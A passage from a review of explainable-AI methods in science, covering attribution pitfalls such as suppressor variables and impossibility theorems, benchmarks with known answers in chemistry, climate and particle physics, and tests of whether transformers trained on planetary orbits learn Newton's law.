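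A common check on attributions fails for a related reason. Analysts often remove an input and see whether the predictions get worse, assuming that removing an important input should do more damage. Fixing the monitor's reading at zero raises the detector model's mean squared error from 0 to 1, which is no better than always guessing that the signal is zero. The check therefore shows that the model's accuracy depends on the monitor, but not whether the monitor carries any information about the signal.

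Haufe and colleagues trace these problems to how the methods are developed. Researchers typically start with an algorithm and never state what a correct answer would be, so the algorithm itself defines the problem. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to find out what users need to know, turn this into a formal problem, and only then design a method. They want researchers to analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers before working on secondary qualities such as robustness. One requirement they propose, the statistical association property, is that a method may credit an input only if that input is statistically associated with the target. In the detector example, a method can meet this requirement by computing the covariance between each reading and the model's output. This covariance is 1 for the detector and 0 for the monitor.

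This requirement is too strict for some purposes. Suppose the target is the product of two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method that meets the requirement would give no credit to either input and leave the prediction unexplained. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, accept that looking at inputs one at a time is not enough and try to solve the problem with causal knowledge.

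Their example is a blood test for diabetes after a patient has eaten breakfast. Both diabetes and a large breakfast raise blood glucose. Conditional Shapley values suggest that a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, because the breakfast could also explain a high reading. In the modified version, the analyst still observes the input of interest but treats the other known inputs as if someone had set them by hand, which cuts their links to their causes. Breakfast then gets an attribution of zero. For the detector event, the same calculation gives 2.25 to the detector and 0 to the monitor, so the attributions no longer add up to the output of 2. The analyst must also already know which variables cause which. Physicists can realistically know this for a detector they built themselves, but are much less likely to know it for a data set from which they hope to learn the causes.

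It is hard to say how much suppressors matter in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says that their effect may vary considerably between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data from the relevant field. Physicists have particular reason to run such simulations, since they often install monitors specifically to subtract a background.

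### Impossibility theorems

Suppressors can mislead people who use attributions to learn about the data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that some methods can also fail to reveal simple facts about the model itself, such as whether its output would rise if one input rose slightly.

Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild conditions, as does the usual version of SHAP.

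One model computes $g(a)-b$ and another computes $h(a)-b$, where $a$ is the detector's reading and $b$ is the monitor's. The function $g(a)$ equals $a$, while $h(a)$ rises as $1.5a$ until $a=4$ and then falls as $10-a$. Both functions are 0 at $a=0$ and 5 at $a=5$. When $a=5$ and $b=3$, every complete and linear method with a zero baseline therefore gives the detector 5 and the monitor −3 in both models. Someone who knows only these attributions can't tell whether a slight increase in the detector's reading will raise the output, as in the first model, or lower it, as in the second.

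The proof generalises this construction. One can fix a model's behaviour near the input in any way one likes, then bend the function elsewhere until the attribution takes any chosen value. Now suppose someone uses the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Let Sens be the lowest probability of a correct decision among models with one behaviour, and Spec the lowest among models with the other. Then

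$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1 ,$$

and a coin toss already achieves a total of 1.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously, that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood, and that the family of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent functions, which is true of neural networks of moderate size. The theorem describes the worst case in that family. The bent model $h(a)-b$ would mispredict the signal by 2 whenever the detector reads 4, so a physicist who knew that the model being explained was accurate could rule out the bent one. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that knowledge about the data or the training may help. But they also found that in a family of simple curves with a random coefficient, the attribution had the wrong sign between a quarter and half of the time, and in their tests on trained networks both methods were usually about as accurate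 as guessing.

Several cases escape the theorem:

- If the analyst knows that the model is linear, attributions identify its behaviour correctly.
- Gradients correctly describe the effect of a small enough change, because they do not depend on a distant baseline.
- Conditional Shapley values are not linear in the required sense, since they give the detector 2.25 instead of 5. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for them but did not prove one.
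- An analyst can run the model many times with slightly different inputs and see what happens. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant change more than 90 per cent of the time without any false alarms, provided that there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result, about ranking strongly correlated inputs by importance. If equally accurate models rely on different inputs, no ranking can be faithful to each model, the same for all of them, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of inputs. In the previous section's example, the model $2a$ relies only on one descriptor and $2b$ only on the other, so no ranking that orders the two can be faithful to both models. An analyst can avoid the contradiction by reporting the descriptors as tied. The core proof takes four lines and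 has been verified in the proof-checking language Lean.

### When the question is about the model

Defenders of attribution reply that many critics expect an explanation of a model to describe something other than the model. If the monitor's cable came loose and its reading dropped from 3 to 0, the model's output would rise from 2 to 5, as the attribution of −3 predicts. An engineer who wants to know how a faulty monitor would affect the results needs that number, and a method that gave the monitor zero would be misleading.

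Chen and colleagues tested this defence on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default on a loan. They ranked each applicant's characteristics by Shapley value and set them to the average one at a time, from the highest down. The predicted risk fell much further when the Shapley values were calculated by breaking the correlations between inputs than when they were calculated from conditional expectations, which also assign importance to characteristics that the model hardly uses.

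Attribution can also expose a design fault. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. They noticed that several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different neighbours. The network's architecture did not fully combine the information about atoms with that about pairs of atoms, so atoms of the same element with the same number and type of bonds always contributed equally. Finding this fault in the network did not require knowing the true cause of the molecule's activity.

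The preference reverses to conditional sampling when the question is about the process that produced the data, and Freiesleben and colleagues agree. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then fitted a model that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group. Conditional Shapley values found more of the 40 genes than the version that breaks correlations, because they spread the credit over the whole group. A training method that spreads weights among correlated genes had a similar benefit, even with the version that breaks correlations, so the credit a gene received depended on the training method as well as the attribution formula.

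## Do explanations come out right when the right answer is known?

Different attribution formulas give different answers, and for real data nobody knows the true contributions to check them against. Some researchers therefore invent problems whose answers they know. They write a rule, label data with it, train a model on the labels and see whether an explanation of the model points to the rule. If it doesn't, the explanation may misdescribe the model, or it may correctly describe a model that learned something other than the rule. Researchers need to know which happened, because the first problem calls for another explanation method and the second for different data or training.

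### Invented binding rules

Drug researchers train networks to predict whether a molecule will bind to a protein, and they want to learn from them which groups of atoms cause the binding. In *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018) replaced the protein with 16 invented rules, such as "binds if it contains both a fluorine atom and a carbonyl group". They took real molecules from the ZINC database and balanced each data set so that every combination of present and absent groups occurred equally often. They trained two kinds of graph network, a graph convolution network and a message-passing network, and held back about a tenth of the molecules for testing.

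McCloskey and colleagues computed the attributions with integrated gradients. The baseline was an "empty" molecule whose features were all zero. A neutral baseline should get a binding probability of 0.5, so they had to add copies of the empty molecule to the training data, half labelled as binding and half as not binding. These copies made up two thirds of every training batch.

They scored each explanation by its attribution AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen atom from the groups in the rule ranks above a randomly chosen atom from the rest of the molecule. A perfect explanation scores 1 and a random ranking scores 0.5. For groups that must be absent, they reversed the ranking. The prediction AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen binding molecule ranks above a randomly chosen non-binding one.

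| Rule for binding | Graph convolution: prediction | Graph convolution: attribution | Message passing: prediction | Message passing: attribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Naphthalene | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The predictions were close to perfect for nearly all the rules. The attributions were good for rules about a single group but tended to get worse as the rules became more complicated.

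To find out whether the explanations or the networks were at fault, McCloskey and colleagues altered molecules near atoms that had received undeserved credit. One molecule satisfied the rule about an amine, an ether and a phenyl group, and the network gave it a binding probability of 0.97, but some of the credit went to atoms in nearby rings. When they inserted a carbon atom between the amine and those rings, the molecule still satisfied the rule, but the probability fell to 0.20. They found at least one such molecule for every rule with a poor attribution score, and concluded that the networks had learned the wrong rules. Tests on the held-back molecules had not revealed this because those molecules shared the database's accidental correlations.

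This is good evidence that the networks had not learned the rule, since a network that had would not have changed its answer, but it is weaker evidence that the explanations were right. McCloskey and colleagues assumed that integrated gradients described the networks faithfully, and took the alterations that changed the networks' answers as confirmation. But they chose the alterations by hand, and networks that had not learned the rule might also fail when someone changes atoms that integrated gradients had not wrongly credited. Comparing the two kinds of change would be a stricter test.

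Simpler models can have the same fault. *Attribution Methods Reveal Flaws in Fingerprint-Based Virtual Screening* (2020) used invented rules to test models that receive a molecule as a list of the fragments it contains. Logistic regression and random forests (collections of decision trees) predicted the labels extremely well, but their attributions often missed the rule. Tests on altered molecules again confirmed that the models had weaknesses where the attributions were wrong.

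In 2020, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues published a broader benchmark comparing several explanation methods on graph networks. *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021) reran three of its tasks. In one of them, the networks learn the Crippen formula, which estimates how a molecule divides between oil and water by adding up a contribution from each atom, so the correct attribution for every atom is known. Methods based on class activation maps, which use the activity in a network's last layers, did poorly on this task in both studies. The 2021 paper suggests that the reason lies in how the task was constructed.

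Its main experiment added penalties during training that made the networks' internal representations less redundant. This raised the attribution scores for some combinations of task and network and did not significantly lower any. The explanation methods did not change, so their scores partly reflected how the networks were trained. A ranking of explanation methods is hard to interpret if the networks differ in how well they learned the rule.

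### Sea temperatures with a known contribution from every point

One benchmark from climate science makes it possible to separate the two faults. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each map gave the deviation from normal at 458 points, with the same correlations between points as in real observations. They then computed a regional climate variable as a sum,

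$$F(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{458} C_i(x_i),\qquad C_i(0)=0,$$

where each $C_i$ is a line with several bends. Relative to a baseline of normal temperatures, the contribution of point $i$ is exactly $C_i(x_i)$, whatever the temperatures elsewhere. A neural network trained on these data explained 99 per cent of the variation in the output, and a linear regression explained 65 per cent.

Mamalakis and colleagues compared the attributions with the true contributions on 100,000 test maps. Four methods had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the true contributions: integrated gradients, the gradient multiplied by the input, the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, and setting one input at a time to zero. The plain gradient had almost no correlation, since it can have the opposite sign to the contribution, as it does wherever warming would raise the output but the water is colder than normal.

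In one example, a popular variant of relevance propagation that counts only positive signals between units showed the whole Atlantic raising the network's output when it had lowered it. Other methods got the Atlantic right on the same network, so the explanation was at fault. The variant did not make this mistake on a linear model, which suggests that a method can pass a simple test and still fail on a more complicated network.

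The linear regression had the opposite fault. Its explanation described the model exactly, because in a linear model the slope multiplied by the input is what that input adds to the output. But the explanation's average correlation with the true contributions was only about 0.55, entirely because the model could not represent the bends in the true relationship.

A follow-up with image-recognition networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), argues that researchers can fairly blame an explanation for a mismatch only if the network is almost perfect. Its network classified just over 99 per cent of the test images correctly. Even that accuracy may not be enough. In the temperature benchmark, neighbouring points warm and cool together, so a network could probably rely on one point instead of its neighbour with little loss of accuracy. That might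 account for some of the gap between 0.8 and 1.

These benchmarks have an undisputed answer because the inputs do not interact. If the output were the smaller of two inputs, as with the two reagents in the previous section, researchers would first have to agree on how to divide the credit between the inputs.

### Jets from top quarks

The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle, and when it moves fast enough, its decay products merge into a single jet. In *A Detailed Study of Interpretability of Deep Neural Network based Top Taggers*, Khot, Neubauer and Roy (2022) used two million simulated jets to study networks that separate such jets from ordinary ones. They had no invented rule to check the explanations against, so they compared the explanations with known physics and retrained the networks to test them.

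For one network, relevance propagation gave a jet's momentum a very large share of the credit for identifying ordinary jets. But momentum was nearly useless for this, because the data set contained only jets between 550 and 650 gigaelectronvolts, and ordinary jets and the other kind had similar distributions within that range. Khot and colleagues traced the problem to the credit that an input receives for its average value. Suppose a network divides the momentum by 100 and adds the result to each jet's score. Momentum then contributes between 5.5 and 6.5, but about 6 of this is the same for all jets and cannot help to distinguish them. The original credit was a valid division of the network's output, but it did not show which inputs helped to separate the jets. Subtracting the credit for the average value gave a more sensible ranking.

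The same network received several measures of how a jet's energy clusters around one or more axes. Khot and colleagues replaced one input at a time with a fixed value and recorded how much accuracy the network lost. Two clustering measures ranked above the jet's mass, although each almost duplicated another input. A new network trained without the near-duplicates did about as well. Khot and colleagues point out that the ranking was right about the original network, which did depend on those inputs. The ranking was misleading only as a guide to the information needed to recognise a top jet.

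Symmetry can also supply a known answer. *Explainable AI for Jet Tagging* (2026) applied three explanation methods to three kinds of jet tagger whose inputs included an angle that, by symmetry, carries no information. All nine combinations correctly treated the angle as uninformative. The check is useful, but it tests only whether a method gives credit to one useless input. The best method depended on the tagger.

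The paper's other conclusions need more caution. It reports that the taggers rediscovered standard measures of jet structure and that one tagger's output was nearly equivalent to a particular measure, but the correlation was about 0.65, which leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. For ordinary jets, removing the parts that an explanation had highlighted hardly changed the output. The paper treats this as a success because, in theory, such jets have no single distinctive part, but the result could have been the same if the explanation had highlighted the wrong parts.

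### Do learned potentials follow chemical principles?

Esders and colleagues had no exact answer to compare with, because the strength of the interaction between two atoms in a molecule has no unique definition. They tested machine-learned potentials against four general expectations instead. Their method extends relevance propagation to "walks", the sequences of atoms along which a graph network passes information. If $R_W$ is the relevance of walk $W$, the strength of the interaction between atoms $i$ and $j$ is the share of the total carried by walks that pass through both:

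$$s_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{W\ni i,j}|R_W|}{\sum_W |R_W|}.$$

Two widely used networks, SchNet and PaiNN, met three of the expectations. The strength of an interaction depended on the elements involved and the property being predicted. It also depended on the surrounding atoms. Finally, the networks used information from farther away for properties that depend on the whole molecule. The range was about 4 ångströms for the total energy, which is roughly a sum of local contributions, and about 7 ångströms for the energy of the highest occupied orbital.

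The two networks differed in the details, however. When predicting energies, SchNet treated interactions between bonded nitrogen atoms as the strongest, while PaiNN treated them as the weakest. Esders and colleagues could not say which network was closer to the truth.

The expectation that interactions should weaken as a power of the distance failed. In the PaiNN networks that Esders and colleagues tested for this, the decline was usually closer to exponential. They blame the cutoff distance, beyond which atoms exchange no information directly. More distant atoms can influence each other only through intermediate atoms, and the number of walks connecting them falls exponentially with distance. The measure of interaction strength adds up these same walks, so some of the decline may come from the measure itself.

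They also checked whether the explanations could identify potentials that fail in use. They trained five versions of PaiNN on a small peptide and ran 30 simulations of its motion with each. They counted a simulation as failed if the energy left a plausible range, which usually meant the molecule had broken apart.

| Layers that exchange information | Cutoff (Å) | Force error (kcal/mol/Å) | Failed simulations |
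|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 15 | 0.25 | 22 of 30 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.14 | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 0.27 | 4 of 30 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.33 | 11 of 30 |

The one-layer and two-layer versions had the same force error, but only the one-layer version was unstable. According to the explanations, its interactions stopped weakening beyond about 5 ångströms, which is chemically implausible. The five-layer version is less informative because it also had the largest force error.

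A more convincing comparison used two three-layer networks that differed only in whether a smooth function reduced the interactions to zero near the cutoff. Their force errors were 0.163 and 0.159, but 1 of 30 simulations failed with the function and 24 of 30 without it. In the explanations, the unstable network's interactions grew stronger again at long distances, a difference that was not visible in the force errors. The simulations confirmed this difference without relying on anyone's opinion of the explanations. But Esders and colleagues tested only a few networks and deliberately gave some of them extreme settings, so it is unclear how well the method would predict failures among ordinary potentials.

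### Why a chemist's approval is weak evidence

Most explanations are never tested against a known answer. Researchers show them to a specialist or compare them with what specialists already believe. Hödl, Robinson and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability Techniques for Chemical Language Models*, coloured the atoms that mattered most to a network's solubility predictions. They chose solubility partly because chemists' intuition could help validate the results. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) likewise reports that early work on jets confirmed that networks give importance to the quantities theorists expect.

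Such a comparison can mislead because what the chemist believes, what the explanation highlights and what the model uses may all differ. Suppose a network predicts which molecules cause mutations. Chemists know that a nitro group attached to a benzene ring often does, but in this data set the harmful molecules also happen to be larger, and the network has learned to go by size. An explanation that highlighted the nitro group would look right to the chemist, even though it misdescribed the network. If a correct explanation spread the credit over the whole molecule instead, the chemist might discard the explanation method when the fault was in the model. Chemists can also be mistaken or disagree, as they did about ethane.

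Explanations can also match the known answer because they were trained to. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Molecular Property Prediction*, calculated explanations from a network's gradients and attention weights, which control how much it uses each part of a molecule. During training, they added a penalty whenever the explanation failed to favour the groups that chemists had marked as responsible for toxicity. They then scored the explanations by how well they matched such marks, and reported improvements of up to 14.3 per cent over other methods. The penalty may have trained the network to rely on the right groups, or it may have changed the explanation more than the reasons for the prediction. The explanations could match the chemists' marks in either case. Replacing a marked group and checking whether the prediction changes would be more informative.

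### From invented rules to real data

If a method misdescribes a model that has learned a simple invented rule, there is little reason to trust it in harder cases. Success is harder to interpret, because it may depend on conditions that real problems lack, such as labels without errors, an almost perfect network and a cause consisting of a few named groups. *On Discrepancies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions* (2024) warns that attribution methods usually behave differently on different data sets and networks, so a method's rank in one benchmark may not hold elsewhere.

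As a compromise, McCloskey and colleagues proposed keeping the real molecules and inventing only the labels. Suppose chemists think a certain group of atoms makes molecules bind to a protein. They label each molecule in the real data set by whether it contains that group, train a network on those labels and look at its attributions. If the network fails to learn the rule even from perfect labels, it would probably do no better with measured ones.

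The researchers tried this with ADRB2, a protein that many drugs target. The proposed binding rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain ending in a charged nitrogen. The network's prediction AUC was 1.0, but its attribution AUC was only 0.11, far worse than a random ranking. The attributions consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen, which was evidently enough to identify the "binding" molecules in that collection. When the researchers altered one molecule so that it no longer satisfied the rule, the network still gave it a binding probability of 0.995. The test exposed a weakness in the data set and the network, but it did not show whether the proposed rule was correct.

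The right answer can also come from measurements. *Structure-Aware Compound-Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* (2025) compares pairs of molecules that share most of their structure but bind to a protein with different strengths. The difference must come from the atoms they do not share, so a good explanation should assign those atoms an effect in the measured direction. This test is closer to real chemistry, but the measurement gives only the combined effect of the differing atoms. If the direction is wrong, the test does not show whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

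The masking test of Janisiów and colleagues in the previous section also has a clear correct result and uses a network trained on measured data. But it tests how well the masking hides atoms, not whether the network has learned what makes a molecule soluble.

### Explanations in words

Language models can turn attributions into sentences, which are easier to read but harder to score. In *Extracting human interpretable structure-property relationships in chemistry*, Wellawatte and Schwaller (2023) built XpertAI, which fits a decision-tree model to chemical data and finds the model's most important inputs, for example with Shapley values. GPT-4 then draws on scientific papers to write an explanation. Three chemists rated XpertAI's explanations for five problems, along with text from ChatGPT alone and plots of the Shapley values.

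ChatGPT's text scored higher for accuracy than XpertAI's, although the chemists considered it less specific to the data. Wellawatte and Schwaller suggest that experts find familiar general statements easier to confirm. If so, the ratings measured whether the statements were true of chemistry more than whether they described the model. For one problem, about porous materials, XpertAI also mentioned several properties that it had taken from the papers. These may well matter in the materials, but they were not among the model's inputs.

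The *ChemExplain* benchmark (Chen, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests verbal explanations of chemistry itself, using 1,180 multiple-choice questions from 383 published papers. Each question shows a molecule or reaction, describes an observed effect and offers four explanations, each based on a different feature of the structure. All four features are present, and the correct answer is the explanation given in the source paper.

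The best model, GPT-5.4, answered 78.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were within a percentage point of it, the best open model scored 58.8 per cent, and ChemVLM, a specialised chemistry model, scored 34.0 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Eight chemists averaged 73.3 per cent on a subset of 600 questions, on which GPT-5.4 scored 76.7 per cent. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026, so these scores are not the limit of what AI can do.

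The average does not show how differently people and models score inside and outside a person's field. One organic chemist answered 94.1 per cent of the questions in his own field correctly, compared with 70.6 per cent for GPT-5.4. Outside his field, he scored 42.3 per cent and the model scored 84.6 per cent.

A chemist read the reasoning that GPT-5.4 wrote for its 140 wrong answers on the subset. The model misread the structure in 10 cases and lacked some chemical knowledge in 30. In the other 100, it recognised the features and had the relevant chemical knowledge but chose the wrong feature as the main cause. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so Chen, Baker and colleagues tested the classification by asking the questions again with extra information. The table shows how many questions GPT-5.4 then answered correctly.

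| Original error | No extra information | Structure described | Chemistry explained | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Misread the structure (10) | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Lacked knowledge (30) | 5 | 7 | 21 | 23 |
| Chose the wrong cause (100) | 14 | 17 | 16 | 19 |

Describing the structure corrected most of the perception errors, and explaining the chemistry corrected most of the knowledge errors. Neither corrected many of the wrong choices of cause, and the improvement from 14 to 19 was not statistically significant. The extra information described how each feature could produce the effect but deliberately did not rank them, so the model still had to weigh them against one another. The same pattern appeared between models. GPT-5.4 made 90 per cent fewer perception errors and 80 per cent fewer knowledge errors than ChemVLM, but only 38 per cent fewer wrong choices of cause.

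Part of the reason seems to be that the model tends to choose explanations that are common in chemistry. For example, it might choose a carbonyl group's pull on nearby electrons over an unusual contact between a hydrogen and an oxygen atom, even though the contact mattered more in the molecule shown. More textbook knowledge would not necessarily correct this. Chen, Baker and colleagues instead instructed three weaker models to look for evidence in the picture for each option and to discount explanations that were only plausible in general. The models' scores rose by 3.1 to 5.3 percentage points.

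The answers in ChemExplain are less certain than an invented rule, because each is a paper's interpretation of its results and an observed effect can have several causes. At least five of the eight chemists chose the paper's answer for 94 per cent of the questions without having seen the paper, and 90 of GPT-5.4's 100 wrong choices were on those questions. The model's wrong choices therefore usually disagreed with most of the chemists, although the chemists could share a mistake about causes.

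## Does a network that predicts physics well contain the laws of physics?

In the early seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move along ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rules predicted their positions accurately but did not explain why the orbits were ellipses. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to tides and falling objects. So one can predict the positions of planets well without knowing the law of gravity, and several groups have used orbits to test what a neural network learns from predicting them.

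### A transformer trained on orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, to predict the positions of planets. They simulated ten million solar systems with one to ten planets each and wrote every system as a sequence of coordinates. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, much as a language model treats words. The network had 109 million parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens. Its predictions for new systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999).

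In Newton's mechanics, a planet's future motion depends only on its current state (its position and velocity relative to the sun, and the masses). Suppose one sequence records a planet every week, another records it every six months, and both end with the planet in the same state. The sequences look very different, but a network that worked from the state would treat them alike.

Vafa and colleagues test for this with what they call an inductive bias probe. They invent a quantity that depends only on the state, give the network 100 examples of it and fine-tune the network, which means continuing its training on the new task. So few examples leave many possible answers for other orbits, and the way the network fills the gap reflects its inductive bias. They repeat this for 100 invented data sets. For any two sequences $x_i$ and $x_j$, they then measure how similar the network's answers are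 on average,

$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb E_D\big[(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j))^2\big],$$

where $m_D$ is the network after fine-tuning on data set $D$. They compare the result with that of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state instead of the sequence. If the network worked from the state, the two would agree for every pair. In fact the network gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in very similar ones.

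Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict gravitational force. They gave it the force at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and its predictions for the remaining points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on force magnitudes from about 9,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to five random samples of its predictions. The correct law was $F\propto m_1m_2/r^2$. The search returned a different false law for each sample, and three of the five, including $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, did not contain the distance. The same search found the correct law all five times when applied to an oracle's predictions.

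Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructs a different law for each sample. This may read too much into the formulas. A single fine-tuned network made all the predictions, and the samples were different random selections of test points. If the predictions follow no simple formula, the search will return whichever formula best fits each selection. The five false laws are therefore weak evidence about what the network had learned, although they are good evidence that it had not learned Newton's law.

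The comparison with the oracle is also uneven, because the oracle received the masses while the network had to infer them from the orbits. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration, and the simulations ignored the planets' pull on one another, so the orbits contained practically no information about the planets' masses. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by giving the network the true force at two points in each test system, so that it only had to work out how the force depends on distance. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces in each orbit to a maximum of 1, so the masses did not matter, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion depends on both masses. The search again returned a false law, $F\propto m_1/e^{r}$.

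Such networks may instead learn only as much about a system's state as prediction requires. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next move in the board game Othello, then fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but had enough of it right to give the correct set of legal moves. What a network learns from prediction can still help with other tasks. After training on games, a transformer judged which colour had more pieces with 96 per cent accuracy, up from 75 per cent, but its scores on the inductive bias probe did not improve.

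Vafa and colleagues gave three leading language models of 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) an orbit with about 2 per cent of the forces filled in. These models also made mostly poor predictions of the remaining forces. The researchers did not tell them that the numbers were forces, however, and far stronger models now exist.

### When a transformer learns ellipses and when it learns forces

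*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to three features of the set-up and proposes a remedy for each.

One is the division of the coordinates into bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers that starts out random, so it has to learn from data that bin 3,500 lies next to bin 3,501. To examine the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which looks for a weighted sum of a network's internal numbers that reproduces a known quantity. For the true coordinates, the best weighted sum had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clusters. Liu and colleagues argue that a network that represents positions this poorly cannot reliably calculate a planet's distance from the sun, let alone the force. They concede that it might store the positions in a more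 complicated form, and its accurate predictions suggest that it contained more precise information about them than the probe could recover.

In experiments with simple one-dimensional oscillations, the quality of the map roughly followed

$$1-R^2\approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33},$$

where $V$ is the number of bins and $D$ the number of training tokens. With ten times as many bins, a network would therefore need about 14 times as much data to learn an equally good map.

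Vafa and colleagues found that giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers worked less well than using bins. Liu and colleagues explain that the network predicts each new position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which made the network better at correcting such errors. With the right amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave more accurate predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

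The remaining problem was how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\mathbf r_{t+1}\approx 2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}+\mathbf a_t\,\Delta t^2,\qquad \mathbf a_t=-GM\,\frac{\mathbf r_t}{|\mathbf r_t|^3}.$$

The terms $2\mathbf r_t-\mathbf r_{t-1}$ continue the motion in a straight line, and gravity bends the path. On a circular orbit of radius 1, with $GM=1$ and a time step of 0.2, suppose the last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). The acceleration is then (−1, 0), and the formula gives (0.980, 0.199) as the next position, which is correct to three decimal places. A network given 100 past positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

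Liu and colleagues trained transformers with different limits on how many past positions they could use, then used linear probes to look for the force and the parameters of the ellipse.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer with the short memory had apparently learned to calculate forces, and the one with the long memory to fit ellipses. But probes also found in each transformer the quantity associated with the other, with an R² of about 0.9, so a fairly high probe score does not mean that a network relies on a quantity. The transformer with the long memory also made more accurate predictions, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a fitted ellipse being less sensitive to noise.

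The training data therefore gave no reason to prefer Newton's method. Every orbit was an ellipse around a single fixed sun, and both methods are correct for such orbits. The methods would give different predictions for a planet that passed close to another one, because its path would no longer be an ellipse. The model's design determined which method it learned, as in the case of the two molecular descriptors that were always equal.

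The remedy would also have to change for the original task. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on position. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass by a factor of ten in their simulations, and a network would need at least three positions to infer the mass.

### What a probe can show

A successful probe shows that researchers can read a quantity out of a network, but not that the network uses it. For example, a network could store a planet's distance from the sun in one unit, which the next layer multiplies by zero. A probe would recover the distance perfectly, although the distance has no effect on the output. Researchers can detect this with an intervention, in which they change the stored quantity and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as expected, the quantity matters for the task the network was trained on. The network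 might still ignore the quantity on a new task, and the inductive bias probe tests for this.

Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, which they acknowledge reveal only implicit information and require the analyst to know in advance what to look for. They have shown that forces are present in a transformer with a short memory, but it is an open question whether that transformer would do better on the new tasks that the original one failed.

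The network's internal quantities may also differ from those a physicist would choose. In *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), a network trained on gravitational motion used two internal numbers, each a different weighted sum of the distance and its rate of change. Together, the two sums carry the same information as the original pair. A linear probe can recover the distance and its rate of change because it also computes weighted sums, but it could miss a quantity that the network had stored nonlinearly.

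### Recovering Newton's law by symbolic regression

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had earlier recovered Newton's law from a neural network by building much of mechanics into it (*Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, 2022). They used the positions of 31 bodies (the sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. The positions came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates them from orbits fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw measurements.

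The network calculates the acceleration of body $i$ as

$$\mathbf a_i=\frac1{m_i}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf f(m_i,m_j,\mathbf r_{ij}),\qquad \mathbf f_{ij}=-\mathbf f_{ji}.$$

Here $\mathbf f$ is a neural network and each $m_i$ is an adjustable number. Dividing by $m_i$ imposes Newton's second law, that acceleration is force divided by mass. Requiring the forces between two bodies to be equal and opposite imposes the third law. The design goes back to *Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019), which pointed out that the messages a graph network adds up at each point correspond to forces in mechanics.

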